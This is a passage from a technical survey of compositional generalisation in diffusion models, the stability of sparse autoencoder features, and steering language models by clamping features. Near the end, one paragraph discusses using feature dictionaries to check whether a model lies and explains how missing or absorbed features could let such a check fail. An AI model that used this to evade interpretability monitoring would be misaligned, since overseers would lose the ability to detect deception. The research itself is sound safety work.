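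Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, reported a larger study covering size, position, rotation, number, colour and shape. They trained diffusion models from scratch on synthetic images and measured each attribute with fixed rules, for example by counting separate regions of pixels. In the experiments on pairs of attributes, they trained on about 25%, 50% or 75% of the possible combinations. The table shows how often one of the two attributes was correct in withheld combinations:

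| Attributes combined | Attribute measured | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Colour and number | Number | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and size | Size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and number | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

The last row may make the model look worse than it is. Most of its images contained objects that touched each other, and the measuring program treated them as a single object.

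The variety of combinations mattered more than the number of images. For colour and shape, Sethi and colleagues divided a fixed number of images among more or fewer combinations. Accuracy consistently improved with more combinations, even though the model saw fewer examples of each. Adding images per combination gave no consistent improvement. In a related experiment, accuracy on withheld combinations was about 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

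Values outside the training range were much harder. Models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could draw circles with radii of up to 24 pixels, but failed at 27 and above. Across all out-of-range values tested, accuracy was 52% for size, 30% for position, 53% for number and 68% for rotation. Rotation accuracy varied widely between ten training runs. Four were accurate at every angle, while three made errors of more than 30 degrees near the angle farthest from the training data. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not help with any of the four attributes.

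Out-of-range requests also reveal connections between attributes that the other tests miss. One model trained on size, position, shape and colour was 100% accurate on withheld combinations of familiar values. When Sethi and colleagues requested a position outside the training range, accuracy fell to 32% for shape and about 80% for size, even though the requested shapes and sizes were familiar, while colour stayed at 100%. Requesting an unfamiliar size did not affect the other three attributes. A model can therefore score perfectly on withheld combinations without handling its attributes separately.

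### Composition by adding scores

Instead of requesting a combination from one model directly, researchers can assemble it from models of its components. At each noise level, a diffusion model estimates the score, ∇ₓ log p(x), which is the direction in which small changes to an image x increase its log-probability fastest. To combine several distributions p₁, p₂, … with a shared background distribution p_b, they use the score

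∇ₓ log p_b(x) + Σᵢ [∇ₓ log pᵢ(x) − ∇ₓ log p_b(x)]

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so without noise this is the score of

p̂(x) = (1/Z) · p_b(x) · Πᵢ [pᵢ(x) / p_b(x)]

Each component contributes one factor, as each hidden unit does in a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). The constant Z disappears from the score because it does not depend on x.

The background determines whether the product contains the intended images. Consider pictures with two pixels, each black with a probability of 1% in the background distribution. In p₁, the left pixel is instead black with a probability of 99%, and in p₂ the right one is. The intended combination has two black pixels. The table compares the product above with two alternatives, one that leaves out the background and one that uses an equal mixture of p₁ and p₂ as the background:

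| Picture | No background | True background | Mixture of p₁ and p₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels black | 25% | 98% | 49% |
| One pixel black | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Neither pixel black | 25% | 0.01% | 49% |

Many earlier methods use the mixture because it is the distribution of all the training images. Dividing by it makes pictures with one black pixel unlikely, but does not favour two black pixels over none. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, observed the same problem in computer-generated scenes. When they combined distributions of single objects at different locations and used the mixture as the background, the resulting images often contained no objects.

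They prove that the method produces the intended combination under three conditions:

1. The pixels can be divided into groups that do not overlap, one for each component and one for the rest of the image.
2. Each component distribution changes only its own group, independently of the other pixels, which follow the background distribution.
3. In the background distribution, the groups are independent of each other.

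Dividing pᵢ by p_b then cancels everything outside group i, which leaves

p̂(x) = p_b(x_b) · Πᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ denotes the pixels in group i and x_b the remaining ones. Diffusion adds noise to each pixel independently, so the groups stay independent at every noise level. Ordinary denoising with the exact scores therefore generates images from p̂.

Objects at separate locations in an otherwise empty scene nearly satisfy the conditions. Bradley and colleagues could combine several, but the results got worse as the number of objects approached nine, partly because objects hide and cast shadows on one another. The mixture of training images worked better as a background when each image contained up to five objects, because the additional objects were placed almost independently.

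An artistic style affects every pixel, so it has no group of its own. Bradley and colleagues prove that the formula still defines the right combination if some invertible transformation of the images, known or unknown, produces suitable groups. However, ordinary denoising is guaranteed to generate this combination only if the transformation is a rotation or reflection. In their experiments, yellow objects combined well with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with red, green, brown or grey ones.

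### Errors in the learned scores

The guarantee also assumes exact scores, but a trained network only estimates them. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) argue in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* that this is why ordinary diffusion models fail to extrapolate. The combined images often lie where the component distributions have few training examples, so the estimates there are poor.

They tested this with points in a plane instead of images. The background distribution had a variance of 1 in both directions. One component increased the variance in the first direction to 10, and the other did the same in the second. These distributions satisfy the conditions above, and their combination should have a variance of 10 in both directions. In that combination, a point one standard deviation from the centre in each direction would be at about (3.2, 3.2), but only 0.16% of the first component's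 points are that far out in the second direction.

Soiffer and colleagues measured the distance between the generated and correct distributions. For a combination outside the training data, the distance was 0.11 with exact scores, 0.39 with scores learned from 10,000 points, and 0.97 with scores learned from 100. For a combination well within the training data, it was 0.04 with exact scores and 0.07 with scores learned from 10,000 points. Distances are naturally larger when points are more spread out, so the relative increases are easier to compare. Learning from 10,000 points multiplied the distance by 3.5 outside the training data and by 2.1 within it.

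The damage was much greater when they applied Feynman–Kac correction, a method meant to correct the sampling process. Adding the scores of noisy distributions is generally inexact, even if each score is correct. The method compensates by generating many samples in parallel and repeatedly copying those with the highest weights. When the three conditions hold, there is nothing to correct, so differences between the weights come only from errors in the learned scores. With 256 parallel samples, the distance in the first experiment rose from 0.39 to 2.82.

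In another experiment, the conditions did not hold and the combination was again outside the training data. The correction reduced the distance from 0.64 to 0.08 with exact scores, but increased it from 0.85 to 2.83 with scores learned from 10,000 points. A better sampler therefore cannot make up for inaccurate scores and may make the result worse.

Soiffer and colleagues found similar failures with images of rooms. When almost none of the training images showed a couch and a second object together, the generated rooms often contained only one of the two. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with points, because the product formula itself gives nearly all the probability to rooms with a single object. About 95% of the background images showed empty rooms, 95% of each component's images showed only its own object, and each other type of room made up about 1.7% of each set. Soiffer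 and colleagues describe rooms with both objects as the correct result, but with these proportions the formula gives such rooms a probability of only about 1%.

Adding scores can also work less well than requesting the combination directly. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) compared the two methods on models that draw coloured handwritten digits. When the training data contained all combinations of digit and colour equally often, direct requests produced the correct digit and colour 99.98% of the time and added scores did so 98% of the time. When the training data omitted some combinations, the figures fell to 33% and 7%.

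Adding scores assumes that digit and colour are independent, but the missing combinations make them dependent in the training data, and the model learns this dependence. Gaudi and colleagues therefore penalise this dependence during training. They report that this makes the combinations more accurate.

### Finding components from an example

These methods require someone to specify the components in advance. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, instead search for them in a trained diffusion model, starting from a single image that shows an unseen combination:

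1. They add different amounts of noise to the image and follow the score from each noisy version to a nearby peak of the probability distribution. Each peak corresponds to a clean, typical image. Higher noise levels lead to more general ones.
2. They represent each of these images by a Gaussian distribution centred on it.
3. They select a few that together match the example well. For each pixel, only the best match counts.
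4. They multiply the selected Gaussians, giving each one its own weight at every pixel, and use the score of the product to guide the diffusion model.

If two typical images have the same variance at a pixel, the pixel's expected value in the product is the weighted average of its values in the two images. For example, brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.74.

On coloured digits and photographs of faces, the method did better than using the example alone or choosing the closest category from training. The task is easier than the earlier ones in one respect, because the example already shows the desired combination. The components are whole typical images, so they are closer to prototypes than to parts such as "red" or "seven". Wang and colleagues combine them like parts by letting different images determine different pixels.

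### What a correct image reveals about the model

A model can produce new combinations without representing the scene as a whole. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tests whether networks can draw more objects than any training image contains. Bradley trained three networks of the same design on scenes with one to three objects and changed only how the desired scene was described. The network given a grid marking the locations of all objects could draw up to seven. The network given a grid marking only one randomly chosen object could draw up to two, and the network given a list of coordinates could draw up to three.

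To explain the difference, Bradley measured how the score at each pixel depended on other pixels and on the requested locations. In the most successful network, the score depended mainly on nearby pixels and, at high noise levels, on nearby requested locations. In the other two, the score near a requested location either didn't depend on that location or also depended on distant ones. Bradley proves that a distribution splits into independent regions, each controlled by one condition, exactly when its score has this kind of local structure.

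Bradley then rebuilt the second network so that the score at each pixel could depend only on nearby pixels and locations. With the same training data, its limit rose from two objects to nine. This is strong evidence that local processing enables a network to draw additional objects. The network does not need to represent how many objects the scene contains, because it can draw an object in each region if there is a request nearby. Success on this test therefore does not imply that the network has separate parts for features such as colour and shape.

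The form of the description affected the results in other studies too. The baseline model of Sethi and colleagues uses a linear function to convert the requested size into the network's input. Replacing that function with either of two other common encodings reduced accuracy on out-of-range sizes from 52% to 10% or less. A text encoder may not keep the concepts separate, so Okawa and colleagues used binary digits instead of text.

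Liang and colleagues studied the hidden activity of a model that draws a spot at given coordinates. They joined opposite edges of the image, so that x and y each formed a circle. A factored representation gives each circle its own plane, so it needs four dimensions, while a representation that mixes the two coordinates can form an ordinary doughnut surface in three. In the trained model, the directions for x and y were almost orthogonal, as expected of a factored representation.

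However, the activity occupied about seven dimensions, because different values of x also had nearly orthogonal directions. The model treated positions somewhat like separate categories instead of points on a continuous scale. This fits the results with stripes, where models could combine familiar positions but not fill in missing ones. The model trained only on single stripes had also learned to separate x and y, according to Liang and colleagues, but it could not draw two stripes together. A factored representation is therefore not enough to combine parts, since the model must also learn what a combination looks like.

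The evidence for large image generators is less clear. Bradley recorded the hidden activity of SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, for 24 prompts naming animals, art styles, foods or accessories, and compared the average change that each prompt caused. If the model represented different concepts in perpendicular directions, the cosine similarity between these changes would be zero. It was 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts in the same category and 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts in different categories. Similarity within categories was thus 1.4 to 1.6 times similarity between them, but the same ratio was 1.42 for the model's output in pixels. The hidden activity distinguishes the categories only slightly better than the output does, and it does not fully separate them.

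SDXL's training data are also secret, so a combination that seems new may have occurred in them. Bradley therefore repeated the analysis on a smaller model trained on a known collection of Flickr photographs and found ratios of 1.49 to 1.68. This model could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a scene that appears nowhere in its training data.

Where the training images are available, researchers can also estimate which of them contributed to a concept in a generated image. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compares two changes to the model's parameters: the change that would make the concept more likely, and the change that would result from training on a given image. If the two point in similar directions, the image probably helped the model learn the concept. The method's advantage over earlier ones was particularly large for unseen combinations. It could help distinguish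 a model that learned "cow" and "jumping" from different photographs from one that had seen many jumping cows.

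## Features extracted from large models and whether they recur

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activity of a trained model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features are easy to describe in words, and researchers hoped that they were the parts the model computes with. But the features depend on the size of the dictionary, on how many of them can be active at once, and on the SAE's random initial weights. Between about 2% and 80% of features recur when researchers repeat the SAE's training, depending on the SAE and on how strictly they compare the features.

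### Training and reading a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually train an SAE on one location in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. They record the model's activity vector a for each token in a large amount of text and adjust the SAE's weights to reduce ‖a − â‖² + λS(z). As in the first section, z contains the feature strengths, and â is the vector the SAE rebuilds from them. S(z) penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

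In early SAEs, S(z) was the sum of the strengths, known as an L1 penalty, which makes active features too weak. For example, if an activity vector is 3 times a feature's direction, the best strength is 3 − λ/2 instead of 3. Researchers also keep every direction at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

Newer SAEs control the number of active features more directly. TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs set any strength below a learned threshold to zero and are trained with a penalty on the number of active features. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 language models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. The largest dictionaries contain about a million features, with 10 to 150 typically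 active per token.

A person or a language model then describes each feature, based on the passages that activate it most strongly. Features described this way in GPT-2, an early language model, include ones for reflexive pronouns, the phrase "no longer", words for storage tanks, and words containing the letters "cran".

SAEs can find visual parts too. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs directly on the pixels of handwritten digits. Some of the features were clean strokes and curves, much like the features a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) learns.

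An SAE combines its features much as an RBM does. The active hidden units of an RBM add their weights to the input of each visible unit, and the active features of an SAE add their directions to the activity vector. But an RBM uses the same weights to detect a part and to generate it, while an SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights, so what activates a feature can differ from what the feature contributes to the sum. An SAE is also not involved in generating the data, and its reconstruction omits some of the model's activity.

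Training determines how many features are active in an RBM, but researchers choose that number, k, in a TopK SAE. In the rotated RBM from the first section, the twelve inputs that a drawing produces are a sum of four directions, one per stroke. An SAE with twelve features and k = 4 can reproduce these inputs exactly, using one feature per stroke. So can an SAE with 495 features and k = 1, using one feature per drawing. With k = 2, an SAE could have 66 features, one for each pair of strokes, and would have three ways to describe every drawing. All three SAEs have zero error, so accuracy doesn't indicate which one has found the strokes.

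### Missing and merged features

Larger dictionaries do not simply add features to those of smaller ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, to test whether any could be a complete set of indivisible features.

Their first method, stitching, inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. They compared each feature in the larger SAE with its closest match in the smaller one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Inserting features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so these features contained information it had missed. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these responds to the phrase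 "make sure". When it was active, reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other text for the smaller SAE and 0.29 higher for the larger one.

Features of the larger SAE that were more similar to those of the smaller SAE tended to make the reconstruction worse when added to it, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. Leask and colleagues could instead swap them with their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, which suggested that the larger SAE had merged simpler features.

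Optimising for sparsity favours merging features. In Olah's example of coloured shapes, a dictionary with a feature for every combination, such as "blue square", needs one active feature per object instead of two, but it no longer represents colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues split merged features by training meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the feature directions of another SAE. They applied a meta-SAE with 2,304 features to a dictionary of 49,152, using about four of those features to describe each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of such components, a language model picked the original feature out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

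This is good evidence that many features of large SAEs can be split into components. It is weaker evidence that those components are the model's real parts, because the meta-SAE, like the SAEs themselves, is trained to produce sparse descriptions, and it explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

### Feature absorption

A feature can also fail to respond to inputs that fit its description. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature for words starting with S in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The feature responds to most of these words but not to "short", even though the model can spell it. Another feature, which responds to variants of "short", provides the first-letter information instead. Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*.

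They confirmed this by removing features one at a time. Removing the feature for "short" affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when they first removed the part of that feature's direction that indicates an initial S.

Training favours absorption because it lowers the L1 penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The word "short" has the activity s + t, and other words starting with S have the activity s. An SAE with the features s and t needs both, each at strength 1, to describe "short" exactly, so the L1 penalty is 2λ. If the SAE replaces t with (s + t)/√2, that feature alone describes "short" exactly at strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. The encoder must then keep the feature s inactive for "short",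 which it can do by subtracting the activity along t from the activity along s.

Chanin and colleagues observed the same behaviour in artificial 50-dimensional data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated features.

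They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their figures are probably too low, because they counted a case only if a single feature replaced the main one, which did not activate at all.

*HiPACE* analyses the reverse problem, in which an SAE has a feature for fruit but none for apples or pears. *HiPACE* (2026) calculates that the general feature alone becomes the cheaper description when λ exceeds

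λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

where k is the number of specific features active at once and α is the size of what each adds to the general one. Using one feature instead of k saves λ(k − 1) in penalties but adds an error of α²k, and the two are equal at λ_c. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two specific features and about 0.31 for five.

Such calculations concern the best possible SAE, which training may not find. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated activity from 256 known features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active on average, and trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty. None recovered all the features or merged pairs of them in the predicted way. The reconstructions were almost perfect, but in each setting fewer than 4% of the true features had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.95. The fraction of features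 active at once was 10 to 28 times too high. Training for twice as long in one setting made almost no difference.

Other SAEs have done better on easier data. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) used 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. A TopK SAE with the correct k found directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. For real models, nobody knows the correct k or the true features.

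### How often features recur

Even when a model's features aren't known in advance, researchers can check whether retraining an SAE finds the same ones again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features in each pair one to one to maximise average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

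By this rule, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to describe, such as one for common words in legal language, so a feature with a clear description will not necessarily recur.

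Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder direction had a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the features recurred in at least 95% of them, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

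Even studies of the same layer of the same model can disagree. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and Jedryszek and Crook both trained TopK SAEs on the third layer of Pythia-70M:

| Study | Model | Features | What had to match | Recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
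| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | decoder, in both other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | encoder and decoder | under 2% |

The matching rule explains part of the variation. Paulo and Belrose found that requiring one-to-one matches makes little difference, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Requiring the encoder weights to match as well can matter much more. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's experiments with digits, 48% of the features had a close counterpart when only decoder directions were compared, but only 1.7% did when the encoder weights also had to match.

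The SAE's settings also affect how many features recur. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it, though Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent effect of dictionary size. Lim and colleagues found that the share of recurring features fell from 64% at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. At k = 256, most features were never or hardly ever active.

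Training length may help explain the disagreement over Pythia-70M. Lim and colleagues found that 15% of features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion, leaving out features that recurred in only one of the other two runs. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Finally, features recur more consistently in some types of SAE than in others. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, 81% of the features in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty recurred almost always, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. But the L1 SAEs explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activity, while the TopK SAEs explained 89%.

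Song and colleagues are more optimistic and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models. This figure is the average similarity of matched features, not the share of features that recur. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and half had 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Their theoretical argument uses a theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary, given a suitable set of k·C(n, k)² examples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n features. For their artificial data, the theorem needs 940,800 examples, but their experiment succeeded with 50,000. For 16,384 features with 64 active, it would need more than 10³⁶², so it cannot explain the consistency of real SAEs.

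Most of these figures may also overestimate how robust the features are. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data order in every run, which probably makes the SAEs more alike. A shared starting point can have a stronger effect. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), it explains the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs, which were designed to make features more consistent.

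### What the unstable features contribute

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by removing each kind from the reconstruction and inserting the result into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

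The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. Unstable features therefore tend to respond to fragments of spelling, and stable ones more often to how words are used.

Recurrence also distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which description scores fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features collapsed. Recurrence is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned than a clear description is. It does not show that the feature is a part, because some pressures, such as the one towards absorption, are the same in every run.

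### Several valid descriptions of the same activity

Two SAEs can have different features and still describe the same structure. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. One SAE has three features with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both can reproduce every point on the circle with at most two active features. The first SAE reproduces the point at 60 degrees, for example, by adding its directions at 0 and 120 degrees. But each feature is at least 60 degrees from every feature in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of at most 0.5, so none of the features would count as recurring. The two SAEs share the plane that contains the circle.

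Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of such shared subspaces in GPT-2. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of another SAE almost as well as for those of the first. They also reproduced the effect using artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions and almost always recurred, while the other 20 lay in a single plane and recurred only about 25% of the time.

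The subspace in GPT-2, however, is much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with roughly 620 for the stable ones. They acknowledge that a shared subspace may not explain every unstable feature.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) connect the instability to curved shapes in a model's activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activity for days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures lies along such shapes, called manifolds. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would span the space containing each manifold. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, and all of them spread each manifold over many partly redundant features. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so to every tenth year,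 and others that indicated the decade.

In this account, the part is the whole shape, and a single feature covers only a region of it. This agrees with the transformers of Shai and colleagues, which used a plane to represent each hidden process. To find the features that belong together, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, a standard model of interacting magnets:

P(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

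Here, sᵢ is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not. The field hᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ accounts for its direct relationship with feature j. Features that together span a shape have positive couplings, and features that cover separate regions have negative ones.

The method recovered the groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the features' directions did not identify the groups. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable, because some features respond to several unrelated things.

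If features only cover regions of a shape, some may also appear to recur by chance. If the circle were divided among five features instead of three, every direction would be within 36 degrees of one in the other SAE, a similarity of at least 0.81. All the features would pass a threshold of 0.7, even if no two were the same. Lim and colleagues did find, contrary to their expectation, that features with close neighbours in their own dictionary are more likely to recur.

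Lim and colleagues checked for chance matches by comparing when the features were active. The activity of recurring features and their counterparts had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the next most similar feature. Most matches in these SAEs are therefore genuine. Using six measurements from a single SAE, including closeness to neighbours, they could rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. This could save researchers from training several SAEs.

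### Useful without being unique

Researchers can make features recur more often, but doing so may remove some features. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the weights of their SAEs for Pythia-70M, which raised the share of recurring features from under 2% to about 35% of those still in use. At k = 40, however, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features remained in use. The number of recurring features therefore grew much less than their share did, from fewer than about 330 to about 600.

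Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that unstable directions also help with reconstruction.

Paulo and Belrose propose treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not as a complete list of the features it uses. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the dictionary size that works best for the task. Song and colleagues reply that inconsistent features make results hard to reproduce and force researchers to interpret every new SAE from scratch.

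Whether uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. A feature that reliably detects legal language is useful even if another SAE divides legal text differently, and researchers can test its reliability directly. They should also compare it with simpler methods, because in Chanin and colleagues' experiments, no SAE feature identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same activity.

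Claims about what a model does not represent are harder to support. Some researchers hoped that a complete list of features could help verify that a model never lies. But a small dictionary might lack a feature for lying, and even if the feature is present, absorption could stop it from activating in some cases. Agreement between several SAEs would not rule out either problem, although disagreement would show that a single dictionary is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues released versions of some of their SAEs trained with different random seeds, so others can make this comparison on larger models.

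## Changing one part at a time: prediction, control and trust

Someone who understands part of a generative model should be able to predict what happens when they change it. Researchers test this by intervention, setting a feature's activity by hand and observing how the output changes. In a large comparison from 2025, features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were worse at steering language models than several simpler methods. Results improved in 2026, when researchers labelled the features differently. Most experiments still change one feature at a time, and the effects of two features changed separately can be a poor guide to their effect when changed together.

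### From inspection to intervention

Inspecting an SAE feature shows which inputs activate it, but not whether the model uses it. Suppose a feature is active whenever a text contains legal language. Later layers may ignore it, or it may respond to long sentences, which are common in legal texts. Raising the feature's activity while the model writes about gardening helps distinguish these cases. If the feature is a part that represents legal language, the text should become more legalistic but remain fluent and still be about gardening. The effect should also stay predictable when someone changes a second feature, such as one for French.

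Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a common procedure called clamping:

1. Encode the model's activity vector a into feature strengths z, and rebuild it as â.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = a − â.
3. Replace the strength z_f of one feature with a chosen value α, and decode again.
4. Add e back and pass the result to the rest of the model.

Because the decoder is linear, the four steps reduce to

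a′ = a + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. If the feature has a strength of 20 and the researcher sets it to 100, the procedure adds 80 times its direction. Two clamps at the same layer simply add up, so any interaction between them must come from later layers.

### How separate effects can mislead

Take two invented features of a language model, A for dangerous chemicals and B for requests for instructions. Let a and b be 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off, and suppose that the log-odds of the model refusing a request are

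y = −4 + a + b + 6ab

The last term is the interaction.

| A | B | Log-odds of refusal | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −4 | 1.8% |
| on | off | −3 | 4.7% |
| off | on | −3 | 4.7% |
| on | on | 4 | 98.2% |

A researcher who switches on each feature separately finds that each raises the log-odds by 1. Adding these effects predicts log-odds of −2 for both together, or a 12% chance of refusal, when the true figure is 98%. Starting with both features on and removing each separately leads to the opposite error. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 7, which suggests a total of 14, but removing both lowers them by only 8. The first experiment misses the interaction and the second counts it twice. Measuring it takes all four combinations:

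y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0) = 4 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 6

The formula for double mutations in proteins has the same form.

Interactions can also hide a feature's importance. If the log-odds are y = −4 + 8a + 8b − 8ab, they rise from −4 to 4 when either feature or both are active. When both are active, removing one has no effect, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

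Whether two effects add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a pixel in a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has a field of −4, and two hidden units each add 3 when active. The log-odds of the pixel being black are −4 with neither unit active, −1 with one and 2 with both, so the effects add exactly. The corresponding probabilities are 1.8%, 27% and 88%, but adding the two separate increases in probability would predict 52% with both units active. Anyone who claims that features combine additively should therefore state which scale they used.

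An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs to test. Even the 64 features active on a single token form 2,016 pairs, and larger groups can interact too. Researchers can test only a sample, so a decomposition is most useful if nearly all interactions are small or follow a known rule.

### Steering language models

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, towards a chosen concept. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. The study tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model.

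Wu and colleagues steered the models towards a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models answered ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it penalises some side effects as well as failure to express the concept. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. For each concept, they selected the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and evaluated it on the other half.

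They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | asks the model in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
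| ReFT-r1 | learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | subtracts average activity without the concept from average activity with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | uses the feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, reselected | uses the feature that best detects the concept in labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | learns the direction that best separates the texts | 0.098 | 0.940 |

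The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Reselecting the SAE features greatly improved their detection but not their steering.

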